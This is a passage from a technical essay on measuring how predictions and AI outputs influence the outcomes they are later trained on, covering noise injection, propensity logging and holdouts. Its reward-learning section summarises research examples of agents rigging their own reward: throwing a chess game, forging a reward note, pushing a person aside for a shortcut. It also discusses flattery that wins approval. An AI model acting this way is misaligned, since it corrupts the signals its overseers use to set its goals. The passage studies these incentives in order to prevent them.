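Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, examine when records can reveal the effect of a prediction. The quantity they want is the average outcome Y for a case with features x if an intervention set the prediction to ŷ:

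M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

Suppose a lender's model predicts a loss of 2x on a loan to someone with debt x, and the losses turn out to be 3x. The prediction might have contributed to the losses, because the lender charges higher interest to people it expects to default. At least three explanations fit the records perfectly, but they imply different losses under a new model that predicts x.

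| Explanation of the losses | Current model (ŷ = 2x) | New model (ŷ = x) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and prediction both matter: x + ŷ | 3x | 2x |
| Only debt matters: 3x | 3x | 3x |
| Only the prediction matters: 1.5ŷ | 3x | 1.5x |

Data on more borrowers wouldn't help, because borrowers with the same debt would always get the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no amount of data from a fixed prediction rule can identify the effect.

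Storing the predictions is necessary but not enough. In a simulation based on census data, the researchers trained a second model on 200,000 records that included the deployed model's predictions. The second model attributed the whole outcome to those predictions. When the deployed model changed, the second model did worse than one trained without them.

Ignoring the predictions also adds error. If each unit of prediction moves the outcome by α, switching to a new model raises the squared error by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new models' predictions. For the stamp guide α is 0.5, so a new guide that differs from the old one by £4 adds 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the squared error, the same as being wrong by £2. A performatively stable model avoids this error only until the developer replaces it.

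### Assumptions that can replace an experiment

The most direct solution is to randomise the predictions, so that similar cases receive different ones. Some systems already add random noise to protect people's privacy, and that noise also helps to identify the predictions' effects. But a lender that did this would have to assign interest rates partly at random, which regulators don't allow.

Sometimes useful variation arises by itself. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 700 and rejects everyone else, applicants with 699 and 701 are nearly alike but get different decisions. If everything else changes smoothly at the cutoff, a jump in outcomes there is the effect of the decision. The comparison is little help in estimating the effect on applicants with a score of 500 unless the decision affects everyone equally.

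Errors in the inputs can also help. Two equally able students may get different exam scores by luck, and a model that uses those scores to predict college grades will predict different grades for them. To use this variation, a developer has to know how much of the spread in scores is luck.

Another option relies on the shape of the relationship. Suppose a model predicts x² and the outcomes are 3x + 0.5x². If the developer knows that x's direct effect on the outcome is linear, the squared term must come from the prediction, and each unit of prediction adds 0.5 to the outcome. The records can't confirm that the direct effect is linear, because they would fit equally well if it were curved and the predictions had no effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think predictions and direct effects commonly differ in shape, because large models are often more complicated than the relationships they predict.

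*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) applies causal adjustment to systems that learn from ratings of items they recommended. The method estimates how people would rate an item if an intervention had put it in front of them, using the system's predictions of what they like. Like other causal adjustments, it depends on having the right causal graph.

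### Adding noise to published predictions

An agent that experiments only when it expects to learn something may never produce the variation it needs. The tribe described by Halpern and colleagues could discover its mistake by skipping one sunrise ritual, but it is certain of its theory and so sees no value in the test. A rule that adds noise to the agent's actions can produce this variation even when the agent has no doubts.

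Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed such a rule for a search engine. In one kind of case that concerned them, a classifier labels search results as news partly because many people click on them. If the search engine then features those results, they get more clicks, and the classifier becomes more confident that they are news.

Let ŷₜ be the prediction for a case in period t. Square brackets show what the system published in that period, and ∅ means that it published nothing. Wager and colleagues define feedback as:

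feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅]

This is the difference between the system's next prediction after it published its current one and what its next prediction would have been if it had published nothing. Only one of these potential outcomes happens. Turning the system off would reveal the other, but many programs in a large software system may depend on its predictions, and it may be unclear what they should do without them.

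Instead, the method makes small changes to what the system publishes:

1. Compute each prediction as usual, draw a small random number ν for each case, and publish ŷₜ + ν.
2. Compute the new predictions in the next period.
3. Regress the new predictions on the noise.

If feedback is linear, the slope of this regression estimates how much each unit of published prediction adds to the next one:

β̂ = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, ν) / Var(ν)

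Today's and tomorrow's predictions are nearly always correlated, for many reasons. The random noise added to today's predictions has no connection to trends, tastes or the quality of a search result, so it can be related to tomorrow's predictions only if publishing the noisy predictions changed something. The developer doesn't have to guess how that change happened.

Suppose the stamp guide covers 10,000 stamps and adds noise with a standard deviation of £1. A stamp that the guide happens to overstate by £1 will sell for 50p more on average, and the next edition will use that price, so the slope should be 0.5. If the new predictions would otherwise have a standard deviation of £5, the standard error is:

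natural standard deviation / (noise standard deviation × √n) = 5 / (1 × 100) = 0.05

The estimate will usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out the possibility that the guide has no influence. With only 10p of noise, the standard error would be 0.5, and the developer would need a million stamps to bring it back to 0.05.

Precision also improves if the developer first subtracts the part of tomorrow's prediction that can be forecast from today's. If the remainder has a standard deviation of £2 instead of £5, the standard error falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

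Once the developer has estimated the slope, they can subtract the guide's influence from later sales. If a stamp sells for £20 after a prediction of £20, the guide accounts for £10, and the other £10 is evidence of what the stamp would have sold for without the guide. Wager and colleagues give formulas for judging whether this correction is worth the added noise. If predictions average £20 with a standard deviation of £5, ignoring the feedback produces a mean squared error of about 106. Correcting for it produces about 2, half from the noise and half from the error in the estimated slope.

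Feedback can be nonlinear. For example, a search engine that features every result above some score may create a sudden jump in clicks at that score. Let f(y) be the feedback from publishing y. Adding noise ν changes the next prediction by f(ŷₜ + ν) − f(ŷₜ), and comparisons at many levels of ŷₜ can be combined into a curve. In practice, this takes two regressions. The first estimates the usual next prediction at each level of ŷₜ, and the second fits f to how the actual predictions deviate from that estimate. The developer has to choose in advance where the curve may jump.

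Wager and colleagues tested the added-noise method on a classifier that their search engine was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 historical records, used half to fit the classifier, and added artificial feedback to the rest over five simulated periods. Half a dozen rules increased certain features by random amounts after a positive prediction. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump at zero, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. This is good evidence that small amounts of noise can reveal a realistic effect, but the researchers did not look for feedback in a live system in this experiment.

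### Effects that small noise can miss

A regression on the next period's predictions measures only the effects that have occurred by then. In the stamp example, £1 of noise adds 50p to the next price, which adds 25p to the one after, and so on. A guide that permanently overstated every stamp by £1 would eventually raise prices by £1, twice the 50p effect measured by the regression.

Other delayed effects are harder to calculate. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from the new behaviour, and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. Measuring only the immediate response would have missed this lasting change.

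A prediction for one case can also affect outcomes in others. Suppose a stamp's price rises by 50p for each £1 added to its own prediction, and by another 20p for each £1 added to the average prediction for all stamps. Independent noise averages out to about zero across the guide, so the regression estimates only the 50p effect. A new edition that raised every prediction by £1 would raise prices by 70p. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that changing one person's prediction and deploying a new model for everyone are then different interventions. To measure the effect of deploying a new model, a developer has to change the predictions for whole groups that don't influence one another.

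Adding noise of about £1 also reveals little about what would happen if the guide were £10 out, because collectors might then stop trusting it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a model gradually and measuring again at each step.

The hardest effect to estimate is that of publishing no prediction at all. Wager and colleagues can estimate how feedback differs between two published predictions, but a constant added to all the feedback would cancel out of every comparison. They set this constant so that average feedback is zero, and call the choice rather arbitrary. The £10 in the stamp example depends on assuming that the guide's influence is exactly half of its prediction. If having a guide at all also made collectors more willing to buy and added £2 to every price, the noise experiment would give the same slope of 0.5, but the stamp would sell for £8 without a guide.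 Publishing a prediction of £0 wouldn't reveal the price without a guide either, since collectors would read it as a claim that the stamp is worthless.

### Adding noise to text

A developer can't add numerical noise to a sentence, but can choose at random which of two answers each user sees. The users in the earlier example echo the system 70% of the time and otherwise judge correctly 80% of the time. If 100 of them see the right answer and 100 see the wrong one, about 94 and 76 will agree, respectively. The echoes add about 70 to both totals, so they cancel out in the difference, which is 18 percentage points with a standard error of about 5. The developer can therefore tell which answer is probably right without knowing the echo rate. Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment used this design.

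The comparison assumes that users echo both answers equally often and that those who judge for themselves are right more than half the time. If one answer is better written, its lead may come from the writing. The comparison also gives half of the users a wrong answer, which might be acceptable for a trivia question on which the system is undecided, but not for a question about drug doses.

It is safer to keep the claim fixed and vary how the system presents it. A developer could randomly add or leave out a compliment, a confident opening or an extra paragraph of explanation. If the compliment raises approval by 10 points, those points are output-caused signal, because the claim is equally right with or without the compliment. The developer could then subtract those points before training, or stop rewarding compliments.

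Language models already choose their words partly at random, but this natural variation is hard to use for isolating the effect of a single feature, because two sampled answers to the same question usually differ in tone, length and content. If confident answers are also more often correct, correctness is a confounder, and comparing approval for confident and hesitant answers won't isolate the effect of tone. Deliberate edits have a milder version of the problem, since rewriting an answer to sound more confident can easily remove an important caveat.

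### Testing whether a user is biased

Sometimes the unknown factor is how the user interprets what happens. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success. An AI system sees the choices but not the results, and tries to infer whether the user perceives the results accurately.

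Suppose a biased user sees 75% of successes and 15% of failures as successes. An option that really succeeds 60% of the time will seem to succeed 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 51% of the time. The user will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the true rate were 51%. Biechy and colleagues prove that no record of choices, however long, is enough to tell these two users apart. In their simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than chance.

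With confirmation bias, by contrast, the more confident users are in an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failure for a success. The system can test for this by making a favoured option fail several times in a row. A biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given it up.

In simulation, the system needed 16 rounds to classify users with 95% accuracy when it could force them to keep choosing the option, and 27 when they were free to switch. Unbiased users who could switch had about ten failures on average, instead of 16. The intervention doesn't always work, because an intervention can separate two explanations only if they predict different responses to it. If a user's bias is fixed and they never mistake a failure for a success, forced failures look the same to that user and to an unbiased one, so the two keep making the same choices.

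Biechy and colleagues also had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, classify the simulated users. It was right about half the time when given only the users' choices, and at best 68% of the time after the interventions. Its confidence scores separated the two groups considerably better than its yes-or-no answers did, so those answers made poor use of the signal it had detected.

Real users would probably leave long before the sixteenth failure, and a user who keeps choosing an option may have good reasons the system doesn't know about. Biechy and colleagues say systems should never fabricate outcomes for real people. They suggest low-stakes tests with people who have agreed to take part, using counter-evidence those people can verify. For example, a chatbot might show a participant a real study that contradicts their view and see whether the view changes.

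### Rewards that an agent cannot steer

Random noise is unrelated to the system's goals, so it measures influence that doesn't serve those goals. But an agent that learns its goals from people while pursuing those goals can have an incentive to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions meant to prevent this.

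Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, R a reward function it might learn, and π its policy. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows:

Σ P(h | π) E[R | h], summed over h, does not depend on π

This is the expected-belief rule applied to rewards. The second condition is stricter. A process is *uninfluenceable* if learning about the reward consists entirely of learning facts about the environment μ, which the agent's actions can't change:

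P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over μ

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer from the first parent the child asks. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the child learns that banking is the goal, but becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if the goal turns out to be medicine.

| What the parents would say | What the child can do by choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
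|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Choose the career | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Decide the career if the parents would disagree, without changing the 50% chance of each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Both give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Only find out what the answer is | Uninfluenceable |

In the first case, the child will ask the mother even if it loses 1 point in either career by asking, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. The child gives up the point to get the answer it wants, even though it learns nothing from that answer.

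Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. White and black are each still 50% likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so reversing the rule doesn't change the expected reward function. But the agent will reverse it, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

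Armstrong and colleagues show that basing any learning process on what would have happened under a fixed default policy makes it uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour could write the note itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward the person would have written had nobody turned the agent on, a forged note gives it no information about its goal.

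The test used a small grid where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per step. The default was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its true reward | Reward with the counterfactual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visit the mother for an answer it could predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
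| Both say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor". But its learning rule kept the goal at half banker and half doctor until the agent asked. With the goal split this way, it expected 4.9 points from taking the money, so it avoided asking.

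The counterfactual rule requires knowing what would have happened under the default, which is the same problem as estimating prices without a stamp guide. The rule also conflicts with keeping people in charge. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, because an agent can influence the people who modify it. Making the process impossible to influence requires settling many details in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

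### Excluding influence through a chosen path

A developer may be content for an agent to influence most things, as long as it has no incentive to influence a few. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. Its main example is people's preferences. The developer specifies a default action and scores every other action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default, so the agent gains nothing by changing that part.

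In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. If the person's position is designated as delicate, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so pushing opens no shortcut and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent still takes the short way, because it can respond to changes in the person's position without having a reason to cause them.

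Farquhar and colleagues then simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed but didn't stop their drift, and it didn't noticeably reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an agent's incentive to influence people is enough only if its unintended influence is harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

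Adding noise can't generally supply the numbers this method needs. Experiments alone can't identify how much of an action's effect passes through a particular path once effects extend beyond a single time step. The score combines two histories that never occur together, one in which the agent acted and one in which the delicate part developed as if the agent hadn't. A simulator can combine them, but the result depends on the simulator's assumptions.

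The method also removes the reward for useful influence. A tutor scored as if the student's knowledge had never changed would get no reward for a good lesson. A chatbot's developer could treat raters' beliefs as delicate and score each answer by how raters would have judged it without reading its argument. This would remove the reward for invented statistics, but also for a sound proof that corrected a rater's mistake, because both work by changing what the rater believes. To reward only the proof, the developer would need to know which arguments are sound, which is often what the ratings were meant to establish.

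## Logging what was shown, how likely it was, and what was believed before

If a developer chooses outputs partly at random and records how likely each choice was, they can estimate how a different policy would have performed without running it.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, developed this approach for the system that places advertisements on Bing's search pages. Instead of testing a change by giving some users the new version, they asked how the system would have performed if a different model had been choosing the advertisements while they collected their data. A test on users requires engineers to build the new version in full first, typically takes a couple of months, and uses traffic that other tests need.

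Comparing groups in old records can give the wrong answer. In one medical study, open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive treatment in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because doctors mostly used it for large stones, which are harder to treat. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance that someone with stones of that size got the same treatment reverses the result, to 83% for surgery and 78% for the alternative. This correction is right only if nothing except stone size influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. The developer of an automated system can avoid this assumption by using a random number generator to make the choice and recording the odds.

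### Reweighting the log

The recorded probability with which the system chose the output it showed is the output's *propensity*. For each case i, the log contains the input xᵢ, the output aᵢ, the propensity pᵢ and the result rᵢ. The *inverse-propensity* formula then estimates the average result under a new policy π:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ] × rᵢ

If the new policy would show an output twice as often as the old one did, each record of that output counts double.

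The estimate is right on average, whatever the old policy was, as long as that policy gave every output the new one might choose some chance. For an input x, the old policy shows output a with probability p(a | x), so the expected weighted result is:

Σ p(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × E[r | x, do(a)] = Σ π(a | x) E[r | x, do(a)], summed over a

The old probabilities cancel, leaving the average result of running π. The derivation depends on the output having been chosen at random. Among cases with the same input, nothing else about a case affected which output it got, so the results recorded after output a are a fair sample of what happens when the system sets the output to a.

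Suppose a chatbot shows answers in style A with probability 0.9 and in style B with probability 0.1. The developer wants to know how well a policy that uses each style half the time would perform.

| Style | Times shown | Approvals | Weight under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 540 (60%) | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 |
| B | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |

The raw average is 62%. The weighted average is (540 × 0.56 + 80 × 5) / 1,000 = 70%, which is correct for an even mix of 60% and 80%.

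The cost is precision, because half of the estimate now rests on 100 showings. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360

The 1,000 records provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted records. For a policy that always used style B, they would provide only as much as 100.

One log can be used to compare many policies. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that uses the formula to choose news stories for the MSN homepage, among other things. The uncertainty of the estimates grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies compared, and the developer can evaluate policies that nobody had thought of when the data was collected. At MSN, the service picked a story at random 33% of the time, and the trained policy still raised clicks on one part of the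 page by more than 25% compared with the editors' ordering.

The estimate leaves out users' slower reactions. Bottou and colleagues point out that users who see irrelevant advertisements can learn to ignore all advertisements. A log from a period with few irrelevant ones doesn't contain that reaction, so reweighting the log can't reveal it.

### Recording the right probability

Agarwal and colleagues list several ways such logs go wrong. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and a typical system then stores the editors' story with the probability of the story the model chose. A chatbot's log would have the same fault if a safety filter replaced the model's answer. A log may also store a reference to a user's browsing history instead of the history itself, and by the time the model is trained, that history includes clicks made after the decision. Results that arrive at different speeds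 also cause errors. Clickbait, for example, gets its clicks quickly, so at first it looks better than it is. The service therefore records the input, output and propensity at the moment of decision and waits the same amount of time for every result (ten minutes at MSN).

An output's probability is harder to log for language models. During reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the text while another updates the model. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) explain in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same words, and that the generating program may be using an older version of the model. Many systems also drop unlikely words before choosing one. If a model gives four words probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the system drops the last, the first word's real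 propensity is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. Li and colleagues say the generating program has to report the probabilities it actually used, along with the exact tokens, because splitting the finished text into tokens again can give a different sequence.

These differences can ruin training. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on number puzzles for 40 steps.

| Program that generated the answers | Accuracy, differences ignored | Accuracy, differences corrected |
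|---|---|---|
| Current model | 46.5% | no correction needed |
| Current model with less precise arithmetic | 26.4% | 46.0% |
| Original model throughout | 0.2% | 32.0% |

The correction combined reweighting with a second adjustment. Nie and colleagues used a similar ratio of probabilities in training Meta's AI characters.

### Outputs missing from the log

Suppose the developer of the chatbot with two styles wants to evaluate a policy that uses style A half the time and a new style C the other half. The formula returns 30%, as if nobody would ever approve of style C. The weights average 0.5 instead of about 1, which is a warning sign. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) states that the old policy must have had some chance of choosing every output the new policy might choose. This log doesn't meet that condition. If the old policy never varied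 its outputs, the developer has to add some randomness first, as Wager and colleagues did with predictions.

Very small propensities also make the estimate unreliable. If the old policy showed an output once in 1,000 cases and the new one would always show it, a single approval in a log of 1,000 records moves the estimate by 100 percentage points. Bottou and colleagues discard records whose weights exceed a limit, which they set at about the fifth-largest weight in the data. They then report a range for the estimate. If the remaining records represent 95% of what the new policy would show, the missing 5% can add at most 5 percentage points to the approval rate.

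Extreme weights are normal for whole texts. If a new model makes each word of a 500-word answer just 2% more probable than the old one did, the answer's weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) add in *OTROPE* that developers often can't obtain the probabilities, because they use other companies' models through services that don't reveal them.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested reweighting on nearly 5,000 ChatbotArena prompts and five versions of a chatbot. At first the effective sample was under 1% of the data. A technique for evening out the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. For versions that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were of a kind the new version would typically write. Evening out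 the weights can't supply answers the log lacks, so reweighting can fail even when the effective sample is large.

The experiment also shows why developers should save propensities when the model writes the text. Landesberg and Narayan recomputed them afterwards. When they evaluated a copy of the model that had produced the logs, every answer should have had a weight of 1, but the weights varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the data.

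### Repairs for language models

Landesberg and Narayan recommend having the new version write fresh answers and scoring them with a cheap AI judge that the developer has calibrated against a small set of expensive labels. This method ranked 94% of pairs correctly on average, although the expensive labels came from GPT-5, not people. A small sample of new labels revealed that the calibrated scores were 0.31 too high for a deliberately unhelpful version. Fresh answers solve the problem of missing text, but no user has reacted to them, so the evaluation depends entirely on the judge.

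Another approach is to pool data from similar texts. Xiang and colleagues have an AI judge score the new model's answers, then correct the average using the judge's errors on old answers that people have labelled. Old answers count for more if they are close in meaning to the new ones. Kiyohara and colleagues do something similar when learning which prompt to use for each user, so that one reaction provides information about every prompt that would have produced a similar sentence. Pooling assumes that similar texts get similar results, but the software that compares texts may rate two medical answers as nearly identical when they differ only in the dose.

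For agents that take many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) replaces reweighting with a learned simulator of the environment, in which the new agent can act. This removes the need for propensities, but errors in the simulator cause errors in the estimate.

The simplest repair is to randomise a few discrete choices and leave the writing alone. Suppose a system draws a style a, and a model then writes text s in that style. If the new policy changes only how often it picks each style, the weight is:

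[π(a | x) × P(s | x, a)] / [p(a | x) × P(s | x, a)] = π(a | x) / p(a | x)

The tiny probability of the text cancels. It also cancels for choosing a prompt, deciding whether to search the web, or deciding whether to ask a clarifying question, but not for evaluating a new model, because then P(s | x, a) changes as well.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) reduced a health coach's behaviour to eight options, each combining one of three tools, or no tool, with a concise or detailed style. A policy of always using a tool scored highest by one overall measure, but it seemed to lower the estimated satisfaction of people who knew little about health and were confident in their own abilities. The study had only seven students and 280 ratings, so it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about tools. Ozolcer and Bae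 also had to estimate afterwards how likely the coach had been to choose each option. A developer can avoid this by having the system choose at random and record the probability of each choice.

### Approval that the output itself won

Reweighting corrects for which outputs the system tried. It does nothing about approval that an output wins by influencing the person who judges it.

In the earlier example, users echo the system 70% of the time and otherwise judge correctly 80% of the time. If a developer shows them a right answer and a wrong one equally often, then uses the log to evaluate a policy that always gives the wrong answer, the formula correctly estimates that 76% of them would approve. The formula recovers E[r | do(a)], the average reaction to showing an answer, which includes the answer's influence on the user. Similarly, the 80% approval of style B could come from clearer explanations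 or from flattery, and the estimate of 70% for the even mix would be correct in either case.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved a version of this for search engines. People click on top results partly because they trust the ranking. If γ is the probability that a result is relevant, then at a given position:

P(click) = αγ + β

Here β is the click rate for irrelevant results and α is how much relevance adds to it. Inverse-propensity weighting multiplies each click by a number, and no multiplication can remove an added constant. Vardasbi and colleagues show that, unless the developer already knows which results are relevant, no set of weights reliably ranks results correctly when trust varies by position. Their correction subtracts β first:

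γ = (click rate − β) / α

For the echoing users, β is 0.76 and α is 0.94 − 0.76 = 0.18. If 85% of reactions to a large set of answers are approvals, then (0.85 − 0.76) / 0.18 = 50% of the answers are right. When users approve of right and wrong answers equally often, α is zero and the formula has no solution, because the approvals contain no information about how many answers are right.

The correction requires the rate at which users approve of wrong answers, and it is sensitive to small errors in that rate. A developer who believed the rate was 80% when it was really 76% would conclude that only 36% of the answers were right. Vardasbi and colleagues estimate the rate from click logs by assuming that trust depends only on a result's position. A chatbot's answers have no such simple measure of persuasiveness, so a developer needs other information about why users approved of them.

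### Further fields to record

| Field | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The user's answer and confidence before seeing the output | Separates people who agreed already from people who changed their minds |
| What the rater could see, and what they opened | Shows whether the rater had any way to discover a mistake |
| The source of each text: a person, a tool, or a named version of a model | Lets a later system count copies of one observation once |
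| Later outcomes, with dates | A return or a failed test can overrule early approval |
| Missing results, with the reason if known | Separates satisfied silence from a user who gave up |

The second field can make a signal useful even when it looks worthless. In the earlier example of the cancelled flight, a customer's thanks was weak evidence that the cancellation had gone through, because few customers checked the account before replying. If the log shows which customers opened the account page, the developer can learn from those customers alone, since they say thanks only when the cancellation went through.

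Some results may be missing because of the output itself. If users rate 80% of short answers and 40% of long ones, the developer can count each rating of a long answer twice as heavily. Ozolcer and Bae made this kind of adjustment to account for the one-fifth of the coach's turns that nobody rated. The adjustment works if, among similar turns, people who rate are as satisfied as people who don't. It fails if users leave without rating because the answer was bad, or if the output keeps a bad result out of the data, as Composer's broken tool calls did at Cursor.

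Filling the gaps with a default value also involves an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues suggest recording a zero if no result arrives in time. This is reasonable for news, where a reader who doesn't click within ten minutes probably wasn't interested. But a chatbot user who goes silent may have got what they needed or given up, so the log should store silence as its own category.

### Answers recorded before the output

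Studies of how people use AI advice often record each person's own answer before showing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses that answer to work out how well the person and the AI could have done with their information combined. That initial answer is just as useful for separating a person's independent judgment from signal that the AI's output caused.

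Suppose 100 of the echoing users state their own answer, see the system's, and then answer again. Assume those who don't echo keep their first answer.

| Before → after | Users if the system is right | Users if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed → agreed | 80 | 20 |
| Disagreed → agreed | 14 | 56 |
| Disagreed → disagreed | 6 | 24 |
| Total agreeing afterwards | 94 | 76 |

A log of final answers contains only the bottom row, where agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.24. Agreement in the first answers has a ratio of 4, the same as when these users judge alone, because 80 agree beforehand if the system is right and 20 if it is wrong. The developer doesn't need to know the echo rate but can read it from the table, since 70% of the people who disagreed at first changed their answer.

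A user who switches to the system's answer has not necessarily made a mistake. The 14 users in the middle row of the first column replaced a wrong answer with a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice, so telling a good change of mind from a bad one requires knowing the right answer. In this example, changes of mind are not evidence that the system is right, because 70% of the users who disagreed with it switch whether it is right or wrong.

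People who check what they read can provide better evidence. If 70% of them switched to right answers but only 35% to wrong ones, each switch would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would be real evidence that the answer is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which recorded people's beliefs before and after they talked to a language model, found that participants generally moved towards the model's guess, but less strongly when it was wrong.

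*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one can't infer reliance on a system's advice when the user's first answer already matches it. Confidence ratings taken before and after the advice partly fill this gap. A user who goes from 60% to 90% confidence has multiplied their odds by 6, from 1.5 to 9. If the system is right 80% of the time on such questions and its errors are unrelated to the user's, its answer justified only a factor of 4, which would have taken the user to 86%.

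Some of the change in people's answers would have happened without the model's output, since people reconsider when asked twice. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) included a control group that could revise its answers without seeing a model's. Without such a group, comparing the answers logged before and after an output counts every revision as an effect of that output.

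A user's first answer may also reflect earlier exposure to the model. Someone who read the same model's explanation yesterday may already agree with it, so the log should include earlier exposure where the developer can know of it. Many users, like the tenant with the faded wall, come because they have no opinion. The form must let them answer "I don't know", or it will record a guess as a belief.

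Asking all users for an answer before showing them the system's output would be tiresome, and committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it. A developer can instead ask a random few per cent of users and record the probability of being asked. Comparing the final answers of users who were asked with those of users who weren't then shows whether being asked changed how people responded.

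## Holdouts and judges who have not seen the output

A developer can ask some users for their own answer before they see the system's output, which gives one judgment the output hasn't affected. A developer can go further with a *holdout*, which is a set of people, cases or judges deliberately kept from the output for comparison. The developer might withhold a prediction from some patients, an answer from everyone on a few occasions, or the system's argument from whoever judges the result.

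### A risk score that treatment makes look wrong

Suppose a hospital's model alerts doctors when a patient's risk of a serious complication exceeds 20%. For one group of patients, the untreated risk is 30%. The alert leads to treatment that halves the risk, so 15% of them have the complication. A new model trained on these records gives such patients a risk of 15% and raises no alert. These patients then go untreated, and 30% of them have the complication. If the hospital keeps retraining, it will alternate between treating such patients and leaving them untreated.

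If doctors respond to the score more gradually, the alternation can stop, but retraining then settles on a wrong score that matches its own effects, as happened with the stamp guide. If doctors treat every patient who scores 30%, and proportionally fewer at lower scores, the score settles at 20%, because at that score doctors treat two thirds of the group and 20% of the group have the complication.

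Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the score from a random set of patients shortly before each update. Doctors treat them as they would without the model, and the new model is trained only on data from these patients. In the example, it would correctly estimate the risk at 30%. If doctors noticed and treated some of these patients without the score, the estimate would be lower, reflecting the risk under ordinary care.

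Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute for a holdout. Suppose half of a group has a risk of 50% and the other half 10%, because of factors that doctors can see but that are missing from the model's data. If doctors treat only the higher-risk half, the untreated patients have a risk of 10%, not the group's average of 30%.

### How many patients to hold out

A larger holdout leaves more patients without a score but improves the score for everyone else. Let N be the total number of patients and n the number held out. Let k₁ be the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost per patient with a score trained on n held-out patients. The total cost is:

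ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Suppose k₁ is 0.05 complications per patient and k₂(n) is 0.04 + 4/n. A score trained on fewer than 400 patients would then be worse than none. Setting the slope of ℓ(n) to zero gives the best size:

n = √(4N / (0.05 − 0.04)) = 20√N

| Patients | Best holdout | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
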